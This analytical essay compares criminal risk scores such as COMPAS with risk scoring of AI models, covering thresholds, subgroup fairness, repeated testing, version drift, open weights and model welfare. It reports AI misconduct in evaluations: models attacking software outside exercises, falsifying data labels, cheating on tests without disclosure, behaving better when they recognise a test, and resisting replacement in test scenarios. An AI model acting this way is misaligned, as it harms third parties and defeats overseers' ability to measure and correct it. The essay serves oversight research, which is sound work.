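An authority could set different thresholds for different groups to equalise their error rates, but this can have serious drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same false positive rate and predictive value for Black defendants as for white ones, it would have to miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend, compared with the 28% it actually missed. In some cases she would prefer to let predictive values differ, which can bring the error rates much closer together.

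*On Fairness and Calibration* shows that a calibrated score can equalise only one kind of error rate across groups. Any method that does so performs no better than replacing some of an existing score's predictions with random ones. For AI systems, that would mean deliberately ignoring evidence about some of them, which would be hard to defend if the harm were an attack on a power grid.

A better reason for separate thresholds is that the same mistake can do more harm with one kind of model than with another. Nobody can fully withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so releasing a dangerous open model may do more harm than releasing a dangerous closed one. If so, a rule that sets thresholds by weighing the harm from each kind of mistake would give open models a lower threshold.

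A foreign developer may be harder to inspect or to force to make repairs. But some domestic developers are uncooperative too, so a score should include whether the authority can get access and enforce repairs, rather than the developer's nationality. Corbett-Davies and Goel's example of women and COMPAS shows that including a group characteristic can make a score fairer when it adds information about risk. The authority should have to show that a characteristic does so before including it.

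### Subgroup triggers and sample sizes

A subgroup trigger requires action when the rate of harm in any one group exceeds a limit, even if the average stays below it. In the language example, the 20% rate would exceed a 1% limit. This is the most direct remedy for harms hidden by an average, but how well it works depends on its design.

One option is to compare groups by a fixed ratio, as American employers often do with the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a group's selection rate raises concern if it is less than 80% of the highest rate of any group. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and call it a crude test that often flags too many or too few cases.

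A ratio would also work badly as a trigger for acting on AI failures. Suppose action were required whenever one group's failure rate was at least 1.25 times another's. Rates of two in a million and one in a million would require action, but rates of 20% and 18% would not, even though both groups would be getting very poor service. An absolute limit on each group's failure rate avoids both mistakes, and assessors can still use the ratio to decide where to investigate.

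Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an operator tests 20 groups independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Reducing each group's chance to 0.25% lowers the overall chance to about 5%, but makes real problems harder to detect. An operator can instead use a more sensitive trigger for collecting a larger sample from a group, and require stronger evidence before restricting the system.

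A minimum sample size keeps an operator from restricting a system because of two bad answers out of five. But if the operator leaves out groups below the minimum, it will overlook the people it knows least about. If a group has sixty conversations and no failures, the operator can rule out only failure rates above about 5%, so it cannot treat the group as safe under a 1% limit. When a language group falls below the minimum, the operator should have to collect more conversations or test the system directly with speakers of that language.

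More evidence about a poorly understood group can also reduce the unfairness. Hellman argues that more accurate algorithms have less of the imbalance that concerns her, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all their fairness conditions can hold at once when prediction is perfect. No AI risk score will come close to perfect prediction, but better tests in neglected languages would help users whichever definition of fairness an authority adopts.

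### Publishing the errors

ProPublica could study COMPAS because Florida's open-records law gave it access to the scores. It then published its data, which allowed Chouldechova to explain the disagreement and another researcher to find the mistake in the sample. An authority that scores AI systems should likewise publish the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group, so that others can calculate whichever measure they think matters.

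Some of those counts will be missing for withdrawn systems, but the authority can publish how many systems it assessed, restricted and withdrew in each group, how many decisions it reversed, and what retests found. If it reversed 30% of its decisions against small developers and 5% of those against large ones, that would suggest it was wrong more often about small developers, unless large developers had appealed less often or settled privately.

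Operators can publish similar figures for the users of each system, such as failure rates and blocked requests by language. If a group is so small that exact counts could identify someone, operators can combine several months of data or give a range. They should still state how many conversations they reviewed, because otherwise readers cannot tell a group with no failures from one that nobody checked.

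## What differs when the scored entity is a model, not a person

Most of the long-run evidence on risk scores comes from instruments that score people. Some of the difficulties with these instruments are smaller for models, mainly because assessors can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a prisoner. Other difficulties are larger, and a few are new. The moral objections to confining people for predicted crimes also need to be reconsidered, since switching off a model does not imprison anyone.

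### Repeating the same situation

Assessors can put a model in the same situation as often as they like and measure how often that particular model misbehaves. A parole board estimates a person's risk from the records of other people, because it can't repeat his release to count how often he offends.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a measurement of this kind in September 2026, for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the set-up. The model worked on difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated everything it could reach, so nobody was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2%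 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The tests ran with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, so the figures are much weaker evidence about the product that customers use than about the model itself.

Repetition also lets assessors change one condition and run everything again. In an earlier round of AISI's tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Chance can't explain this roughly thirtyfold drop, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 15% and 0.1% to 1.5%. No parole researcher could run such an experiment. The result also means that a model's rate of misconduct in one set-up may not apply in another.

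Capability tests have also become cheap enough to repeat. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run on a simulated company network, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network.

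The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on four tests of conduct. The first is AISI's supply-chain test, and the second is OpenAI's test of whether a model attacks nearby infrastructure during a hard exercise. In the third, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks and had an AI monitor flag serious actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. In the fourth, the evaluator Apollo Research checked whether a model falsified data labels in a simulated research project.

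| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tried to attack nearby infrastructure | 56% | 0% |
| Serious flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra looks better on three of the four tests and more than four times as bad on the other. The first two rows are especially awkward for a risk score because both concern a model leaving its assigned task during a hard cybersecurity exercise, yet they rank the models in opposite orders. An average of the four results would hide this disagreement. An assessor scoring an agent with internet access should give most weight to the first row, while one scoring an office coding assistant might reasonably rely on the third.

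### Too few similar cases

Even a precise rate of misconduct in a test isn't a probability of harm. To estimate that probability, an assessor needs to know how often comparable systems with comparable test results went on to cause harm, and must first decide which systems are comparable. Philosophers call the difficulty of making that choice the reference class problem. It also arises with people, since a prisoner can be grouped with other 30-year-old men, with burglars or with fathers. But a parole board can look up thousands of cases in each group and check whether the choice of group changes the estimate.

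The table gives invented figures for a new AI agent that can run code and has very strong hacking skills. The last column uses the thresholds from the earlier three-action example, where restriction became worthwhile at a 2.5% probability of harm and withdrawal at 20%.

| Comparison group | Systems | Caused serious harm | Rate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial language models | 200 | 4 | 2% | Leave in service |
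| Agents that can run code | 20 | 3 | 15% | Restrict |
| Such agents with very strong hacking skills | 2 | 1 | 50% | Withdraw |

The narrowest group is the most relevant, but it gives the least information because it has the fewest members. If one of two systems is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 10% to 90%. Real assessors may have even less data. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical in cybersecurity, so the group had one member at the time.

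Repeated testing does not fill this gap, because a thousand runs of one model still provide data on only one model. But it can help assessors choose a comparison group. If several older models behaved the same way on the same tests, their later records are a better guide than those of models that only share a developer or used a similar amount of computing power. To make this comparison, assessors would have to keep old models available and run new tests on them.

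### The same flaw in every copy

Suppose a board releases 1,000 prisoners, each with an independent 2% risk of a serious offence. About 20 will commit one, and the number will very probably fall between 11 and 29. Now suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same AI model, which has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy fail on the same day. The expected number of failures is again 20, but there is a 98% chance of no failures and a 2% chance of 1,000.

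Whether failures happen together matters if many at once do more harm than the same number spread out. If emergency services can cope with 50 failures at one unit of harm each, and every further failure causes ten units because nobody is left to help, then 1,000 simultaneous failures cause 9,550 units. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is 191 units, compared with about 20 for independent failures. An assessor who looked at one hospital at a time would see the same 2% risk in both cases.

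Shared flaws also weaken the case for relying on a backup. A hospital that switches to another product built on the same model keeps the flaw, and even another developer's model may have it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five developers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. Facchini does not claim that this preference is unfair, but it shows that models from rival companies can share a preference, perhaps because they learn from similar data.

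Identical copies also have an advantage. Test results for one copy apply to every copy that runs with the same settings. A repair reaches all copies at once, whereas a prison service that finds a successful treatment for one prisoner still has to treat the others.

### When a model recognises a test

People also behave better when they know someone is judging them. Instruments such as the revised VRAG partly avoid the problem by using facts from a person's file, which good behaviour at an interview can't change. A new model has no file, so its score depends largely on how it behaves during tests.

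Models have become good at recognising those tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper also cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's open remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

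A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that knowledge, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models stated that they were being tested. He also cites Hua and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to behave differently in tests, which shows that such behaviour is possible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions, as an assessor should.

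If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a newer version that recognises more tests can have a lower measured rate of misconduct, and so a lower risk score, without behaving any better in real use. Suppose both versions misbehave in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests they recognise. If the older version recognises 40% of tests, assessors will measure a misconduct rate of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.4%. If the newer version recognises 90%, they will measure 1.9%.

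Apollo Research had this concern about its own results for Astra. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. OpenAI reports that Apollo, which had only a few days to test, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. The very low rate of falsified labels in the table above therefore deserves less weight than a result from 10,000 runs normally would.

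Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outside software only when it correctly infers that the software is fake, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the danger in real use. AISI accepts that its evidence would then be much weaker. But it also points out that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before some earlier security incidents. A model that attacks whenever it concludes that its environment is simulated will eventually attack real software by mistake.

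In 2026 AISI obtained better evidence on this point by accident, when it discovered that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It reviewed 122 runs and counted ten with actions outside the permitted scope, nine of them among 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one among 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate of about 3% is compatible with the 6.3% that AISI later measured in simulation, but the tasks differed and one case is very little evidence. The incident does show that models can misbehave in this way outside simulations.

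### Training towards the score

Developers can change a model in response to its score far more directly than a prison can change a prisoner. This is partly desirable, because training can remove a dangerous behaviour, but it is difficult to tell whether training has done that or only taught the model to pass the test. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model had learned to cheat in coding tasks and become misaligned more generally. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent, so a score based on chat tests would have missed it.

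The model may also cheat during testing. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, by exploiting the task or its surroundings instead of solving the problem as intended. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it. As with METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an assessor who doesn't read the transcripts may record a skill that the model has not shown.

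The standard defence is to keep some test items secret. If a model fails 2% of the published items and 9% of equally hard secret ones, the assessor should use the 9% figure and ask the developer about the gap. Secrecy is hard to preserve when an outside assessor tests a hosted model through the developer's interface, because the developer's servers receive every question. The assessor then needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or a supply of new items.

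New items also have to cover new kinds of failure. AISI based its supply-chain test on attacks that models had already carried out, but Help Net Security quotes AISI's warning that assessors must also spot failures "that have not occurred in prior models". A developer can honestly fix every fault on last year's list and still release a system with a dangerous fault that nobody has listed.

### When a score expires

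A person who changes a great deal is still legally the same person, with the same record, but a model's name is a much less reliable identifier. Facchini tested GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same dated version name and identical prompts, and found a significantly different pattern of bias. The preference for elite founders had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size. Facchini did not record in 2025 which version the server reported, so a change by the provider is the most likely explanation but not certain. The other three models from the first round were no longer available in the same way. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but none of the providers whose documents Facchini examined promised a year's notice of changes.

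Changes can also be much quicker. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, asked each day when its knowledge ended, gave a date in August 2026 instead of January on six of 29 days. On those days it also wrote comments about 16% longer and scored proposed reforms lower. A model's account of itself is unreliable, but the combination suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large changes in OpenAI models within about two months, and very different behaviour between the chat product and the developers' interface. A score based on testing one of these should not automatically be applied to the other.

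Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, so an assessor can keep the grades for whatever stayed the same and retest the rest.

| What changed | Grades that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, including by fine-tuning | Who can use the system, and with which tools | The model's capabilities and conduct, and its safeguards |
| A safeguard | The capabilities of the model alone | What the safeguard stops, and how much harmless work it blocks |
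| A tool or permission | The model's capabilities without it | What the whole system can now do |
| Standing instructions or reasoning settings | Who can use the system, and with which tools | Conduct under the new settings |
| The group of users | The model's capabilities | The likelihood of misuse, and performance for the new group |

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 belongs in the second row. It did not change the model's hacking skills, but it made the old assessment of the safeguards obsolete. Changes to the weights have the widest effects, because fine-tuning a model for one purpose can change its behavior in other areas. Kaplan cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

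Kaplan's own experiment suggests that reasoning settings belong in the table. He fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, even a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the model's behavior shifted steadily further as the harmful share increased. An operator that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a fault that the original score did not reflect. Kaplan studied only two small models and caused the faults deliberately, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

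His method of measuring change would suit a regulator. Assessors put a fixed set of questions to the same model twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance. If the answers after an update differ by more than that, the old score is void until further tests explain why. Such checks would catch unannounced changes. Facchini recommends attaching a version record to every response, which would make these changes easier to trace.

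Facchini found that new models usually kept the direction of their predecessors' bias but not its size. A predecessor's record is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging a new model, but a poor substitute for new tests. Incident records should follow a model's weights and any versions derived from them, whatever the developer calls the product. Otherwise, a developer could escape a withdrawal by making a small change and releasing the model again.

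### Weights that nobody can call back

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because it controlled the servers, but a developer cannot do this to a model whose weights it has published. Websites can remove the files and courts can forbid companies to use them, but determined attackers will keep their copies. A risk score produced after the weights are released can serve as a warning but cannot support an effective withdrawal.

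For these models, the assessment that matters has to happen before release and should assume that users will remove the safeguards. Developers can try to make a model harmless even without safeguards by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI tested this on open protein models in October 2026 and found the filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Assessors should therefore fine-tune the model themselves, with about as much money and skill as a serious attacker, and score the result.

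The decision also needs a lower threshold. Suppose keeping a harmless model off the market causes 10 units of harm, and a dangerous one causes 1 unit for every day it is available. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after ten days, a mistaken release causes 10 units of harm, and the cost rule sets the threshold at 50%. If the weights are public and remain useful to attackers for 1,000 days, the harm is 1,000 units and the threshold falls to about 1%.

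That figure assumes attackers would otherwise have nothing similar. If another developer were going to publish an equally dangerous model in 150 days, holding this one back would prevent only 150 units of harm, and the threshold would be about 6%. Open models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. Withdrawing a hosted model because of its capabilities may therefore provide only some months of protection, which are most valuable if defenders use them to repair software.

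Open weights do help assessors in one way, because an organisation that runs its own copy decides when the model changes and so knows whether a test result still applies to the version in use. Its users are also safe from a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5, including a mistaken one.

### The objections to acting on predictions

The oldest objection to confining people for predicted acts is that they don't deserve punishment for something they have not yet done. The law already makes exceptions. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to confine a sexual offender after his sentence because it considered the confinement civil rather than punitive. In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979), the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman compared preventive detention with quarantine, which people accept for someone with a dangerous infection although falling ill is no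 crime.

Concerns about whether anyone deserves punishment give little reason to keep a dangerous model in service. Withdrawing a model does not condemn it, and a product recall need not imply that the manufacturer did anything wrong. These concerns do apply if the authority also fines the developer or publicly blames it, because those measures punish people and should depend on what they did. A developer that tested carefully and missed a flaw nobody could have foreseen may have to withdraw its system, but it does not deserve a penalty for the flaw.

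Critics also object that a score treats a person as a member of a group. In *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), the legal scholar Barbara Underwood discussed the worry that statistical prediction fails to respect people as individuals who can choose what to do. A man with a high score who would never have reoffended may feel he is losing his freedom because of what others like him did.

This objection is much weaker for a model that assessors have tested directly, as AISI did with Astra. It keeps some force when a score relies on the developer's size or nationality, or on the record of other models. In those cases, the developer and its customers are the ones who can fairly complain, and they can ask for a test of their own system. Such a test is usually possible for a model, but a prisoner cannot get an equivalent one.

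In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the right to challenge a risk score. A judge had referred to Eric Loomis's high-risk COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the tool wrongly took his sex into account. The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the scores and that the judge had also relied on other factors. But it held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings to judges about the tool's secrecy and limitations.

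Checking a formula's inputs is a poor substitute for checking how it uses them. Loomis could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't show that the tool gave arrests too much weight. A developer in the same position couldn't show that an assessor had used an outdated version or counted a harmless action as an attack. This objection applies almost as strongly to models as to people, because it protects anyone who stands to lose from a mistaken score. Users have a claim as well as developers, since they may know of harms a withdrawal would cause that neither the authority nor the developer has considered.

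Full disclosure has a drawback for AI that it lacks for people, because developers can train their models on published test items. Northpointe's secrecy protected a commercial product, and publishing the formula would not have let prisoners rewrite their criminal records. A sensible compromise would be for the assessor to give the developer the scoring rules and the transcripts behind any adverse decision, show the remaining test items to an independent reviewer, and retire any items it has disclosed. The appeal procedures described for Fable 5 could include these steps without revealing the whole test.

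### Whether models have interests

So far the people with a claim against a mistaken withdrawal have been developers and users. A minority of philosophers and researchers think the model might have a claim too. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start preparing. It does not claim that any current model is conscious.

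Anthropic has acted on this possibility to a limited extent. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models, but did not commit to acting on those preferences. Anthropic called the welfare argument speculative and also cited the interests of users attached to a particular model and the value of old models for research. It cited safety too, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to misaligned behaviour when it had no other way to avoid being replaced.

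Sceptics reply that such responses show very little about interests. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a "gaming problem", in which a model trained on human writing can reproduce expressions of feeling without having any feelings. Retirement interviews have this weakness, much like safety tests that a model has practised for. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, went further in August 2025, arguing that there is no evidence of consciousness in today's models and that work on their welfare is premature and dangerous because it could encourage people to believe models are conscious and to campaign for AI rights.

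Sceptics about model interests have the stronger case on present evidence, but Anthropic's promise to keep the weights costs little and makes a mistake easier to reverse. The promise also weakens the case against withdrawal. If a model did have interests, taking it offline with its weights intact would be closer to suspending it than to destroying it, and retraining might affect it more. How much any of this should count also depends on whether one considers a single model or every copy running at once, and nobody has a convincing way to decide.

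### Whether models should face a lower threshold

The argument for a lower threshold is that wrongly withdrawing an AI system can do much less harm than wrongly confining a person. Suppose a serious harm counts as 100 units, and a year in prison for someone who would not have caused it counts as 50. Minimizing expected harm then supports confinement only above a risk of 50/150, or 33%. If withdrawing a harmless AI system does only 2 units of harm because users can easily switch to another, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. This justifies a much lower threshold for such systems than for people, and the chance of many copies failing together can lower it further.

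The argument fails when people depend on the system. If withdrawing a model that hospitals use for triage would do 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%, which is higher than for the prisoner. The argument also fails when withdrawal achieves little, for example because the weights are already public or attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It does not apply to scores for people who use AI, such as Anthropic's ARiES, because a person who loses an account over a prediction is still treated as a suspect, though losing an account is far less serious than losing one's liberty.

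With a very low threshold, assessors also need evidence that they rarely have. In the invented population of 1,000 systems, 2% would cause serious harm, so with a 2% threshold every system would be at the limit before anyone had tested it. The authority would in effect ban every system that testing had not cleared. That rule is defensible for publishing the weights of a model with dangerous skills, because nobody can recall them afterwards. For a hosted system that millions of people already use, an authority with such weak evidence should normally restrict the dangerous functions first and keep testing, since it can still withdraw the system later.
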